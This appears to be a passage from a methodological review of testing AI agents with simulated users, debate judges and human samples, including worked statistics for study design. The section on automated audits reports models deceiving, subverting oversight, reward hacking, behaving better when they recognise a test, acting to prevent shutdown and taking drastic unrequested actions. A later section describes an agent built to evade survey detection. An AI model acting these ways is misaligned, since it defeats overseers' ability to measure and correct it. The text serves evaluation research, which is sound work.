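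Approving broken work and favouring one agent are the simulated users' errors that matter most, because they distort the verdict the experiment is meant to collect. Suppose agent A does good work 80% of the time and agent B 60%, and simulated users always approve good work.

| Simulated user | Approval of A | Approval of B |
|---|---|---|
| Approves 10% of broken work | 82% | 64% |
| Approves 90% of broken work | 98% | 96% |
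| Approves 90% of B's broken work but 10% of A's | 82% | 96% |

In the second row, both agents look excellent and A's lead almost disappears. In the third row, the worse agent wins by 14 points, and running more conversations would only make researchers more confident in the wrong answer. Anyone who reads the transcript will notice a switch of language, but a polite user who says the work is fine looks normal unless the reader also inspects the work.

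None of the three earlier sets caught favouritism. On approval of broken work, the faulty version got the better combined score in 63% to 71% of pairs. This is partly because SWE-Together, for example, counts corrections and signs of frustration as bad. A user who approves everything makes few corrections, so she scores well.

The same problem occurs without a planted fault. One real person had asked for a YouTube channel with a logo and a banner. In two replays with an ordinary simulated user, one agent delivered both image files, and the other only wrote descriptions to paste into an image generator. The simulated user called both results "perfect".

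Asking people to spot unrealistic conversations didn't work well either. Raters who saw a sound replay and a faulty one side by side picked out the faulty one 56% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Even when the fault was a switch of language, they were right only 68% of the time.

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues then proposed their own measures, which detected all ten faults. They also chose the faults, so the test favoured their measures, and some detections were weak. When half the simulated users in a group approved broken work, the population measures didn't distinguish that group from a sound one. When simulated users stopped too early, the population score even rose, because the ordinary simulated users talked for longer than real people do.

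The measure of rankings has different weaknesses. Both rankings come from satisfaction scores based on one language model's labels of real and simulated users' reactions, so any bias in that model could affect both and go unnoticed. The score also counts ending the conversation as satisfaction, although some users leave because they have given up.

The researchers used the new measures to compare six simulated users over 351 real sessions. None was best at all three levels. The SimulatorArena user ranked 30 of the 36 possible pairs of nine agents in the same order as real users did. The user built from detailed profiles with Claude Sonnet 5 matched real users' order on 26 pairs, though it scored higher on both individual and population fidelity. The difference of four pairs is small, but it doesn't support the idea that more lifelike simulated users produce better rankings.

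### Language models as substitute judges

Researchers also use language models in place of human judges in debate experiments. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) used weaker models to judge arguments by stronger ones, imitating people who supervise an AI that knows more than they do. When the models were told which answer to argue for, debate beat consultancy (a single model arguing to the judge) on every kind of task, including mathematics and programming. Debate also beat letting the judge answer alone when the debaters had read a text that the judge hadn't, but on other tasks this comparison gave mixed results.

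This design let Kenton and colleagues cover far more tasks than an experiment with people could, and it is still common. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) also uses weaker models as judges. It cites earlier work in which strong model judges agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, but favoured longer answers, answers in a particular position and their own writing. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) lists its lack of human judges as a limitation, especially on subjective questions where a judge's prior beliefs matter.

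A model can match people's average accuracy without making the same mistakes. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), human judges of Covid-19 claims were right 70.1% of the time after a debate, and AI judges without a persona were right 69.8% of the time. If two judges are each right 70% of the time on true-or-false questions and their errors are unrelated, they agree on only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of verdicts. The similar averages therefore don't show whether an argument that fools the model would also fool a person.

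When Rahman and colleagues gave the AI judges personas to match the human participants, accuracy rose to 78.5%. They present this as a reason to consider such judges for supervising advanced AI, which may be sensible if the aim is to get correct verdicts. But a judge that makes fewer mistakes than the people it imitates has failed if the aim is to predict how those people would judge a debate. The safety of debate depends on which lies the judge believes, so the experiment needs to reproduce human errors.

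Models and people can also respond differently to the whole protocol. Carro and colleagues found that human judges became more accurate after reading debates, but weaker AI models did not correct their judgments in this way. An experiment with only those models would have missed the benefit for people.

Substitute judges seem more promising for narrower tasks. In *Debatable Intelligence* (2025), some models agreed with human raters of debate speeches as well as the raters agreed with each other, although the strong models gave lower scores. However, *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that a model's standards for the same question could change with the pair of answers it was comparing. Having the model write down its criteria first reduced this substantially.

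### Whether more capable models are more realistic

More capable models don't reliably make better simulated users. Zhou, Sun and colleagues compared their index with the models' general ability and found a clear link only within the GPT series, where GPT-4o scored 71.2, GPT-5 72.4 and GPT-5.1 73.5. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which came out before GPT-5, scored higher than all three, at 74.7.

A more capable model may even be a less realistic customer in some respects. It reads its instructions carefully, remembers every requirement and explains itself clearly, while many real customers do none of these things. In Seshadri's tests on all 115 shopping tasks, the same agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with the newer Sonnet 4.5. The newer model may have made the tasks easier for the agent, or the benchmark may have been in its training data. Either way,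 a developer could raise the agent's score by about 9 points just by updating the simulated customer.

Most of the models in these comparisons are much less capable than those of late 2026. A stronger model might play a confused customer better with the right instructions or training. But developers train chat models mainly to be helpful and clear, which doesn't teach them to imitate a customer's lapses, such as forgetting an order number.

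### The case for simulation

Testing with simulated users takes much less human time than testing with people. Running 165 tasks with 31 simulated users takes at least 5,115 conversations. Seshadri's participants needed 35 to 40 minutes for four tasks, so the same number of conversations with people would take about 800 hours. A developer who changes an agent every day couldn't recruit a new group of people for each version.

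Researchers can also repeat a test months later with the same simulated user, if the model is still available. Seshadri and colleagues considered using Claude Sonnet 3.5, which τ-bench's creators had used, but Anthropic had retired it. Even with the same model, results vary by chance, and in Seshadri's tests the success rates had standard deviations of 1 to 4 points across three runs.

The greatest advantage of simulated users is the control they give researchers. A researcher can test two systems on the same simulated person and see both outcomes, which is impossible with a real person. Each conversation starts with a fresh copy, so there is no practice, fatigue or carryover. The researcher can also change one trait at a time, as Zhou, Hsu and colleagues did with their planted faults, or simulate a user in crisis without putting anyone at risk. These comparisons are exact for the simulated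 user, but they apply to real people only as far as the simulation resembles them.

Simulated users need to resemble real ones least when researchers use them to find faults. If an agent cancels the wrong order for a polite simulated customer who has explained everything, its developer has a bug to fix, even if few real customers are like that. Success with such a customer is much weaker evidence that the agent works, because real customers are harder to serve. To estimate how often an agent will succeed with the public, researchers need at least some conversations between the agent and real people, which they can use to correct the simulated results.

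## Combining simulated users with human participants

How much human data a simulation needs depends on what researchers want to conclude from it. Suppose a developer tests two customer service agents, A and B, with simulated customers. The developer might want to show that A can cancel the wrong order, that it does so in 5% of conversations, that it does so less often than B, or that the two rates differ by 3 percentage points.

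| Claim | What must be true | Human evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| A failure can happen | A real customer could have had this conversation | Someone who reads the transcript |
| How often it happens | The simulated rate for A is close to the real one | Real customers using A |
| Which agent is better | Any errors in the two rates are too similar to change the order | Real customers using A and B |
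| By how much | The errors in the two rates are almost equal | Enough customers using A and B to measure the errors precisely |

Simulated customers can rank two agents incorrectly if they shift the agents' success rates by different amounts. Suppose real customers succeed 60% of the time with agent A and 55% with agent B. If simulation adds 5 percentage points to A's rate and 15 to B's, the results are 65% and 70%, and B wrongly appears better. Equal errors would preserve both the order and the gap. Researchers have to test both agents with people to find out whether the errors are similar.

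Checks on simulated users can miss a small bias towards one agent. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues proposed a ranking measure that almost perfectly distinguished sound groups of simulated users from groups in which everyone favoured certain agents. When only a tenth of a group was biased, the measure scored 0.55, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

### Searching for failures

To show that a failure can happen, the simulated user doesn't have to be typical. This makes simulation well suited to *automated audits*, in which one AI model tries to provoke another into misbehaving. Anthropic released a free tool for this, Petri, in October 2025 and has used it on every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. In May 2026 it handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit. An audit has four steps:

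1. A researcher writes a *seed instruction*, a short description of the situation to create.
2. An auditor model writes the target model's standing instructions, plays the user, and makes up the results of any tools the target uses.
3. The auditor adapts to the target's replies over many turns, and can go back to try another approach.
4. A judge model scores the transcript for behaviours such as deception.

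The first run used 111 seed instructions on 14 models. According to Anthropic, it brought out deception, attempts to subvert oversight and cooperation with misuse. One transcript is enough to show that a model can behave this way, if a person confirms the judge's reading of it and the situation could really occur.

Finding nothing is much weaker evidence. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6 and noted some mild misbehaviour that the company's alignment assessment had missed. METR suspected that similar behaviours remained undetected.

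Audit scores also can't show how often a model misbehaves in ordinary use. Suppose 20 of 200 seed instructions tempt a model to lie, and it lies in half of those conversations. The audit finds lies in 5% of all conversations. Adding 20 more such seeds raises the figure to 9%, although the model hasn't changed. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) acknowledges that the share of seeds that could bring out a behaviour is largely arbitrary, and recommends reading the scores mainly as comparisons between models.

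Even comparisons depend on the auditor. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) changed only what the auditor could read before and during an audit. They scored reward hacking from 1 to 10, here meaning the use of unintended workarounds on impossible coding tasks. Giving the auditor a real codebase lowered one target's average score from 4.8 to 1.3. With a different pairing of auditor and target, giving the auditor transcripts of the target's behaviour on a related benchmark raised the average from 1.7 to 6.1. A summary of the benchmark alone produced most of that rise.

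When GPT-5.6 Sol was the auditor, giving it the codebase to read lowered DeepSeek V4 Flash's score for sycophancy (here, supporting a bad code change under pressure) and raised Grok 4.5's. The gap between the two models therefore depended on what the auditor had read. Each average came from only about 20 audits, and Slater and colleagues don't treat the results for single pairs as separate findings.

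### Models that recognise the test

An auditor that invents a whole workplace makes mistakes, such as tool results that contradict each other. The target may notice them, conclude that it is being tested and behave better than it otherwise would. Anthropic distinguishes these avoidable clues from clues in the task itself, such as unusual authority or conflicting goals, which researchers often can't remove without changing what they are testing.

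Anthropic added a filter that makes the auditor rewrite implausible messages, and revised the seed instructions. Together, these reduced Claude models' signs of recognising a test by a median of 47.3%. Several models also took fewer drastic actions that nobody had asked for. Judging from the transcripts, some of these models seemed to have overlooked the opportunity to act, which now came later and among routine work. A model can therefore score better because the opportunity was too hard to notice.

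Models can also suspect a test without mentioning it. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, showed a judge model pairs of transcripts, one from an audit and one from real use, and asked which was real. If the two were indistinguishable, the judge would pick the audit half the time. It picked the audit 4.6% of the time for ordinary Petri audits, and 32.8% when the auditor could copy from real instructions, tools and codebases. The target's rate of reward hacking didn't change significantly. In a scenario where the target could prevent its own shutdown, the judge picked the audit at most 19.3% of the time. The judge also tended to mistake harmful real conversations for tests, so part of the problem is that models find extreme situations suspicious even when they are real.

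Newer models are harder to fool. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) had the auditor draft four versions of each message and revise each version twice, using feedback from a copy of the target. The share of comparisons in which the audit looked more real rose from 2% to 7% for Claude Opus 4.8 and from 1% to 6% for GPT-5.5.

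More realistic audits also brought out different failures. GPT-5.5 took fewer drastic steps, such as emailing a regulator, because the realistic scenarios rarely contained the blunt provocations that had triggered them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 more often went along with harm embedded in routine work. When Ahlqvist and colleagues used similar computing power for longer audits with more attempts, the worst attempt was more alarming but less realistic. Picking the worst attempt is a reasonable way to search for failures if someone then checks that the worst case could occur, but it would be a poor way to estimate how often failures happen.

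Another approach is to start from a real conversation. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) begins with public coding sessions and lets an auditor continue them. The conversation is a replay up to a certain point and a live interaction afterwards, so the auditor has less to invent.

### Correcting simulated results with a human sample

Claims about rates and differences need data from human participants. Treating simulated outcomes as human ones can produce badly wrong estimates even if most of the simulated outcomes are correct. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) cites a statistical exercise in which a model's labels were 90% accurate. An analysis that used the labels without correction had a bias of roughly 30%, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of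 the time.

*Prediction-powered inference* uses a small human sample to remove this bias. Broska, Howes and van Loon (2025), in *The Mixed Subjects Design*, apply it to experiments that combine people with simulated participants. For a test of one agent, it works as follows:

1. Define the cases, for example 2,100 customer service tasks, and run all of them with simulated customers.
2. Choose 100 of the tasks at random and have people do them with the same agent.
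3. On those 100 tasks, subtract each simulated outcome from the human one and average the differences.
4. Add this average to the simulated success rate on the other 2,000 tasks.

Suppose simulated customers succeed on 78% of the 2,000 tasks. On the 100 shared tasks, they succeed 76% of the time and people succeed 63% of the time. The correction is 63 − 76 = −13 points, and the estimate is 78 − 13 = 65%.

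People alone would have given an estimate of 63%. The simulation raises it by 2 points because simulated customers did 2 points worse on the tasks that people also did than on the rest, which suggests that people happened to get slightly harder tasks. The simulation contributes only this adjustment, so the overall level still comes from people.

Let *Y* be the human outcome on a case and *S* the simulated one, with *n* shared cases and *N* others. Then

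estimate = (average *S* over the *N* cases) + (average of *Y* − *S* over the *n* cases)

variance = Var(*S*)/*N* + Var(*Y* − *S*)/*n*

The variances add because the two averages come from separate cases. Simulating more cases shrinks only the first term.

This version trusts the simulation fully, which can be worse than ignoring it. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, therefore introduced an adjustable weight, written here as *w*:

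estimate = average *Y* + *w* × (average *S* over the *N* cases − average *S* over the *n* cases)

With *w* = 0 the estimate uses only people, and with *w* = 1 it is the same as before. In the example, *w* = 0.5 gives 63 + 0.5 × 2 = 64%. The estimate is unbiased for any fixed weight, because the two averages of *S* are equal in expectation. The variance is now

[Var(*Y*) + *w*²Var(*S*) − 2*w* Cov(*Y*, *S*)]/*n* + *w*²Var(*S*)/*N*

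With unlimited simulation, the last term disappears. The best weight is then Cov(*Y*, *S*)/Var(*S*), and substituting it gives

variance = (1 − ρ²) × Var(*Y*)/*n*

where ρ is the correlation between human and simulated outcomes on the same cases. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, turn this into a rule for planning: the number of people needed falls by ρ². For estimating an average, no other unbiased method can get more out of the same predictions in large samples.

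Without simulation, detecting a difference of 10 points takes 390 people per group. The table shows how simulation changes that number if the correlation is the same in both groups. The last column assumes that human and simulated outcomes have the same variance.

| Correlation ρ | Saving with the best weight | People per group, best weight | People per group, full trust (*w* = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
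| 0.3 | 9% | 355 | 546 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 293 | 390 |
| 0.7 | 49% | 199 | 234 |
| 0.9 | 81% | 74 | 78 |

At a correlation of 0.3, unlimited simulation replaces 35 of the 390 people, which may not justify the work of building it. When estimating a rate, the simulation helps only by showing whether people got harder cases than average, so it adds almost nothing if it barely predicts which cases people fail.

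Measured gains have been small. Hullman and colleagues report that adding 100,000 simulated decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones was equivalent to adding at most 1,275 human decisions. By the formula above, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35. In two surveys, the gains were up to 14%. These studies covered surveys and one-off choices. Conversations with an AI may be harder to predict because the person and the AI can each change their course.

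Better models won't remove the limit entirely, because people's outcomes depend partly on chance. Suppose the success rate for people varies evenly across tasks from 0% to 100%, and simulated users match that rate exactly on every task. With one simulated conversation per task, the correlation with a single person's outcome is 1/3, and the saving is 11%. Averaging ten simulated conversations per task raises the saving to 28%, but it can't exceed 33% however many are averaged. Researchers who use this method should therefore simulate each task several times.

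If each person uses both systems, A and B, on the same case, the relevant correlation is between the human and simulated differences in outcome between the two systems. Simulated users might predict well which tasks people find hard but react identically to A and B, in which case they would help estimate each system's success rate but not the difference between them. Most studies will need a separate group of people for each system, with a separate correction for each, because people usually can't do the same task twice without the first attempt affecting the second.

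Hullman and colleagues also ask whether a researcher with enough human data to estimate the bias still needs the simulation. Often the researcher will not. The method is most useful when each human conversation is expensive, as with doctors, and a pilot has already found a high correlation.

### What the correction assumes

The guarantee depends on how researchers collect the data:

- **Chance decides which cases people do.** Suppose simulated users overstate success by 5 points on easy tasks and 20 on hard ones, and half the tasks are hard. The right correction is −12.5 points. If people do only easy tasks, the correction is −5, and the estimate is 7.5 points too high. The same happens if people abandon hard tasks and researchers drop them.
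- **The population and the system stay the same.** A correction from students won't be right for pensioners, unless researchers can reweight the sample using known differences. Nor does one system's correction fit another. In the opening example, using A's correction of −5 points for B would leave B's rate 10 points too high.
- **The simulated users haven't learned from the human sample.** If researchers adjust the simulated users' instructions until they match the 100 human results, the remaining differences will look too small. They should adjust the instructions on other human data.
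- **Each pair is one independent unit.** Chen and colleagues assume independent cases. If each person does four tasks, the unit is the person, so researchers should average her four human-minus-simulated differences first. They can't pair single turns, because the two conversations diverge. And if researchers want to generalise to new tasks, 10,000 simulated conversations about the same ten tasks still cover only ten.

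The weight causes a further problem in small studies. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe their method as essentially never worse than using people alone, but the theory behind this claim assumes large samples. *No Free Lunch* (2025) shows that if researchers estimate the weight from the same few human cases, the usual formula always reports a lower variance than people alone would give. With 20 cases and a completely useless simulation, the reported variance would be about 5% lower on average. Choosing the weight from an earlier pilot avoids this problem.

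### Simulated pilots

Simulation can also improve a study before any people take part. A simulated run can show that a scenario gives away its answer, that a conversation never ends, or that the software fails to save the final decision. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) uses simulated participants from different demographic groups to check whether people are likely to understand a question as intended. The researchers read the models' reasoning for signs of misunderstanding, and real people later answer the revised question.

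Simulated pilots are much less reliable for choosing which effects to study. Hullman and colleagues cite a replication of 156 experiments in which language models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects. But the models also produced significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where people had shown none. Suppose 10 of 100 ideas for improving a chatbot work. At those rates, researchers using a simulated pilot would select about 8 of the 10 good ideas and 75 of the 90 bad ones, which is no better than choosing at random. Some of the human null results may have been real effects that the original studies missed, so the true error rate could be lower.

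Piloting with simulated users can also make the planned study too small. Simulated users tend to vary less than real ones, and the required sample grows with the square of the standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 10 points in the pilot and 15 among people, the study needs 2.25 times as many participants as planned.

A small human pilot gives only a rough estimate of how many participants simulation will save. If the correlation across 30 paired cases is 0.5, the 95% interval runs from about 0.17 to 0.73, so the saving could be anywhere from 3% to 53%. It is safer to recruit enough people for the study to work without the simulation.

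### When to validate again

Validation applies only to the combination of simulated user, system, tasks and real users that was tested. In the earlier example of two medical chatbots, simulated patients gave both a score of 90%, so the right correction was −7 points for A and −42 for B, which never asked about the decisive symptom. If B's developer updates it to ask the same question as A, its real score might rise from 48% to 83%. If simulated patients still give it 90%, the old correction again produces 48%, and the developer would wrongly conclude that the update had achieved nothing.

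Researchers therefore need new human data after any change to the system that could alter how people respond to it. They also need it after changing the simulated user's model or instructions, or when the tasks or the public's habits change. A test can also go out of date. Anthropic points out that new models may have trained on it or become too capable for it to measure anything useful.

A small check after each update can detect large changes in the correction but not small ones. If the human-minus-simulated differences have a standard deviation of 50 points, 50 new pairs estimate the correction to within about 14 points, which is precise enough to detect the shift from −42 to −7. Estimating it to within 5 points would take about 400 pairs.

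## Planning and reporting a study: a worked design

Suppose a research team wants to know whether debate helps non-expert judges more than advice from a single AI. It has money for 100 judges and a pool of 50 questions, each with a true and a false answer that experts have checked. The team makes these decisions before it recruits anyone:

| Decision | Choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Estimand | The difference in correct verdicts between debate and a single adviser, averaged over adults without expertise and over questions like those in the pool | The team wants a result that holds for new judges and new questions |
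| Roles | The same AI model argues in both groups, and the judge can ask one question after each of three rounds | The groups should differ only in whether the judge hears one side or two |
| Baseline | Consultancy, with an adviser who has to argue for the wrong answer half the time | The team wants to know whether debate protects judges from an adviser that may be lying |
| Unit of randomisation | The judge | Someone who has just watched debates may question a lone adviser differently |
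| Judge training | A comprehension test before random assignment, then two practice questions with feedback | Judges should understand the procedure, but highly trained judges are a different population |
| System version | One dated version of the model, with fixed instructions | An update would change the treatment |
| Stopping rule | Stop after randomising 100 judges | Nobody can stop early because the result looks good |

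The baseline is the easiest choice to dispute, because advice is rarely wrong half the time in ordinary use. The team should therefore report accuracy separately for right and wrong advice. It could also add a group with *double consultancy*, in which the judge reads a separate case for each answer and neither side responds to the other. According to Recchia and colleagues, this was the strongest baseline in one earlier study. The extra group would show whether judges benefit from the rebuttals or just from seeing both sides, but splitting 100 judges three ways would make every comparison less precise.

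In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, consultancy judges questioned the adviser but debate judges read a finished transcript, so the two groups differed in more than the number of sides they heard. The rule about questions avoids this problem. The team also gives the single adviser twice as many words per round as each debater, so that both groups read about the same amount.

Every judge answers her ten questions once before random assignment, so the treatment can't affect these first answers. They record what she already believed, and they also fill in missing data. If a judge quits after six questions, her first answers to the other four count as her verdicts, because an overseer who gives up is left with her original opinion.

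### How large a difference the study can detect

The team makes 50 lists of ten questions, using each question in ten lists. Each list goes to two judges, one in each group. Every question therefore gets ten verdicts per group, so differences in difficulty between questions cancel out in the comparison between groups.

The variance formula for people and questions needs one small change, because each judge now answers only part of the pool. With *p* judges, *q* questions and *n* verdicts in total,

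Var(estimate) = 4σₐ²/*p* + σ_d²/*q* + 4σₑ²/*n*

The team assumes a standard deviation of 0.08 for judges' ability, 0.15 for the way debate's advantage varies across questions, and 0.45 for the remaining noise. The last figure is roughly what right-or-wrong answers produce when judges are right 70% of the time. Then

Var(estimate) = 0.0256/100 + 0.0225/50 + 0.81/1,000 = 0.000256 + 0.00045 + 0.00081 = 0.001516

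The standard error is the square root, about 0.039. For 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, the true difference has to be 2.8 standard errors, or about 11 percentage points.

| Judges | Questions per judge | Questions in the pool | Standard error | Detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 10 | 5.8 points | 16.1 points |
| **100** | **10** | **50** | **3.9 points** | **10.9 points** |
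| 100 | 10 | 100 | 3.6 points | 10.1 points |
| 100 | 20 | 50 | 3.3 points | 9.3 points |
| 200 | 10 | 50 | 3.1 points | 8.8 points |
| 200 | 10 | 100 | 2.8 points | 7.7 points |

Doubling the number of judges helps most, because it halves the first and last terms, which make up 70% of the variance. Doubling the pool gains less than a point but takes none of the judges' time. The first row shows what the team would lose if it gave everyone the same ten questions.

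In most earlier experiments, debate's advantage over consultancy was between 4 and 10 points. The planned study has 73% power to detect a 10-point difference but only 25% power to detect a 5-point difference, so a null result would be weak evidence against debate. Using 200 judges and 100 questions would raise the power to 95% and 44% respectively, so the larger study is much better if the team can afford it.

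The calculation also depends on guesses. If debate's advantage varies across questions with a standard deviation of 0.25, the detectable difference grows to 13.5 points. Ten questions may be too many for one person. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, judges of Covid-19 claims completed an average of 8.8 debate tasks or 6.6 consultancy tasks. If judges in this study managed only seven questions and the team simply gave them shorter lists, the detectable difference would be about 12 points.

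Anyone who repeats the study should write new questions as well as recruit new judges. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* explains that the first result may depend on peculiarities of the original questions, and that a replication often needs more questions than the original had.

### Preregistering conversations that don't exist yet

*Preregistration* means filing a dated plan before collecting data, so that readers can tell which analyses the researchers chose in advance. The team can't file its transcripts in advance, as a psychologist could file a fixed set of photographs, because the transcripts depend on what the judges ask. It can file the model version, the instructions, the questions with their answer key, the word limits and the analysis code. Registries let researchers keep a plan private until the study ends, so participants can't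 find the answers there.

The plan should also say how the team will handle debates that go wrong. AI debaters sometimes refuse to argue for a false answer or switch sides. The team keeps those debates in the main analysis, because a real overseer would face them too, and reports how often they occur. If the software crashes, the judge gets that question again. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends listing such failures beforehand, with a rule for recognising each one, and recording departures from the plan as they happen.

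Researchers usually get their best ideas about why a protocol worked from reading the transcripts, but they can easily find a pattern that fits by chance. To guard against this, the team can read the transcripts from 20 judges, write down categories such as "the judge caught a contradiction", and then test those categories on the transcripts from the other 80.

### Pilots and checks

A pilot with ten people and ten questions from outside the pool would show how long a debate takes, whether judges understand the screen, and whether the false answers are plausible. A researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggested running AI agents through a study first, which could catch broken software before people arrive. The pilot would be far too small to estimate debate's advantage or how much it varies across questions. The team should choose its final questions without looking at which protocol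 did better on them.

A *comprehension check* tests whether participants understand the task. One question here might be whether the adviser can be wrong. Judges get two attempts. Anyone who fails both leaves the study before random assignment, so their removal can't make the groups differ.

Carro and colleagues asked their attention question after the debate or consultancy. They recruited about 690 people and kept 507. They removed those who failed the question or finished too quickly, and removed some others at random to balance the judges' prior beliefs. Excluding judges based on a check that follows the protocol can create a difference between protocols. Suppose a quarter of judges are inattentive and right 50% of the time, while the rest are right 70% of the time, under either protocol. If the check removes every inattentive debate judge but only half of the inattentive consultancy judges,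 the remaining debate judges score 70% and the remaining consultancy judges about 67%. Debate then seems about 3 points better, although it had no effect on any judge's accuracy.

A *manipulation check* tests whether the treatment happened as intended. The team can count the debates in which the two sides actually disagreed, and ask judges afterwards how many AI advisers they heard from. It doesn't exclude judges who answer wrongly. The results help explain a null finding, since a study in which a fifth of the debaters conceded was a weak test of debate.

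### Paying judges and scoring blind

People try harder if accuracy earns them money, and real overseers would presumably have a reason to care about the answer. The team can also pay for honest confidence ratings. Let *r* be the judge's stated probability that her verdict is right, and let *y* be 1 if it is right and 0 if it isn't. She earns a bonus of

£1 × [1 − (*r* − *y*)²]

If she is 70% sure, she earns 79p on average by saying so and 70p by claiming to be certain. The average is always highest when *r* equals her true belief, but few people will work that out, so the instructions should tell them that honesty pays best. The bonus has to be the same in both groups, and it gives judges a reason to cheat by asking another chatbot.

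*Blind scoring* keeps knowledge of the conditions from influencing the results. No person has to score the verdicts, because the answer key existed before the study. People who code the transcripts will see whether there are one or two advisers, but the team can hide the correct answer and the judge's verdict from them. The analyst can write the analysis code using data with shuffled group labels. Judges will know they are watching a debate, but the team can limit expectancy effects by not telling them that another group gets something else.

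### Looking at the results early

If the team checked the results after every 20 judges and stopped at the first p-value below 0.05, its false-positive rate would more than double. A *planned interim look* avoids this by setting a stricter threshold for the early analysis. Under the common O'Brien–Fleming rule with one look halfway, the team stops if the p-value is below about 0.005 and otherwise uses a threshold of about 0.048 at the end. The rule is slightly stricter than necessary here because the first 50 judges cover all 50 questions and so provide 59% of the information rather than half.

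But stopping early exaggerates the effect. After 50 judges the standard error is 5.1 points, so the study could stop only if the observed difference were at least 14 points. If the true advantage were 10 points, every study that stopped early in debate's favour would overstate it. This team wants to know how large the advantage is, and the other 50 judges don't cost much, so it should run the study to the end. It can still watch for crashes, dropouts and suspiciously fast answers, provided it doesn't compare accuracy between the groups.

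### Judges who secretly ask another AI

An online participant may ask a chatbot for help, or an AI agent may complete the whole study in a person's name. The evidence suggests both are uncommon on the better recruitment services, but estimates depend heavily on the service and on how researchers check for AI use.

Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, surveyed 250 Americans about drones in the summer of 2025. They suspected AI use if someone copied a passage from the survey and pasted in outside text, pasted text for every open question, or admitted to using AI. In the standard version of the survey, they flagged 8% of participants on Prolific, which recruits people for research, and 83.7% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. They could not independently confirm these suspicions.

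Their results give little support to the usual remedies. Nobody on Prolific admitted to using AI. The suspected AI users took longer than other participants (a median of 10 minutes versus 6, though the difference could be due to chance), so removing the fastest participants wouldn't catch them. The number flagged on Prolific fell from 4 in 50 to none when participants were asked not to use AI, but this could also be due to chance. When Xu and Malkin blocked copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, 29.4% of responses were low-quality, such as "traffic jam" in answer to a question about data policy.

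*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) reports that these submissions are routinely approved, so approval is weak evidence that a participant worked without AI.

Researchers disagree more about how much AI agents threaten online surveys. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an agent that produced plausible survey data and evaded detection, and concluded that a coherent answer no longer shows that a person wrote it. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) replied that Westwood overstates the danger and confuses separate risks. One of the researchers who wrote the reply works for Prolific, and another used to advise it.

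Westwood showed what an agent can do, but not how many are taking part in studies. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites some evidence on this from a test by Çelebi, Exley and colleagues, in which 98% of Prolific participants passed a video check that only 17% of AI agents passed. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports on a study that flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but around 16% of 400 responses from a thirteenth. Prolific funded that study and made its detector.

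According to *What is the 100% Human Guarantee?*, Prolific refunds researchers twice the cost of any submission that its checks identify as an AI agent. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover agents that the checks miss, and it also doesn't cover people who ask a chatbot for help. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) found that removing bogus participants generally improves the data but that no single method is reliable.

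Secret AI use matters most if it differs between the groups. Suppose judges are right 75% of the time with debate and 65% with a single adviser (consultancy), and an outside chatbot is right 90% of the time. If only the consultancy judges use the chatbot, for 20% of their verdicts, because they want a second opinion, their accuracy rises to 70% and debate's advantage falls from 10 percentage points to 5.

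The team should keep the suspects in the main analysis and report a second analysis without them. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) warns that uncertain detection makes exclusions hard to justify, and the number of suspects may also differ between the groups. Questions about unpublished documents would help, but a judge could still paste the debate into a chatbot and ask who is right. The study needs only about 100 hours of judging at six minutes per question, so the team could run it in a supervised room on its own laptops. This would limit the participants to people who live nearby, but that seems a reasonable trade-off for knowing that they made their own decisions.

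### Guidelines and medical standards

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk from AI, noted that AI evaluation had no design or reporting standards for uplift studies and referred researchers to those of medicine and social science. *Principles and Guidelines*, presented at a workshop in 2026, tries to fill this gap with 33 recommendations, each with practical steps and a reason. They draw on software engineering, economics, medicine and psychology, and rest on five principles. Three are construct, internal and external validity, which Paskov and colleagues used to sort their interviewees' problems. The other two are *statistical conclusion validity*, which means that the data are strong enough to support the conclusion, and *transparency, repeatability and verification*, which means that other people can check the work.

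The four kinds of validity come from a standard textbook by Shadish, Cook and Campbell, and the principle of transparency comes from guidelines that many journals use to promote open science. *Principles and Guidelines* shows why checking matters by citing a project in which other researchers reanalysed published data. They reached the same broad conclusion 74% of the time but closely matched the original estimate only 34% of the time.

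Many of the recommendations apply directly to the debate study, such as naming one main outcome, giving both groups equivalent screens and analysing judges as assigned. Others would require more judges. For example, the recommended significance threshold of 0.005 raises the smallest detectable difference from 11 to 14 points, and bringing it back to 11 would take about 240 judges.

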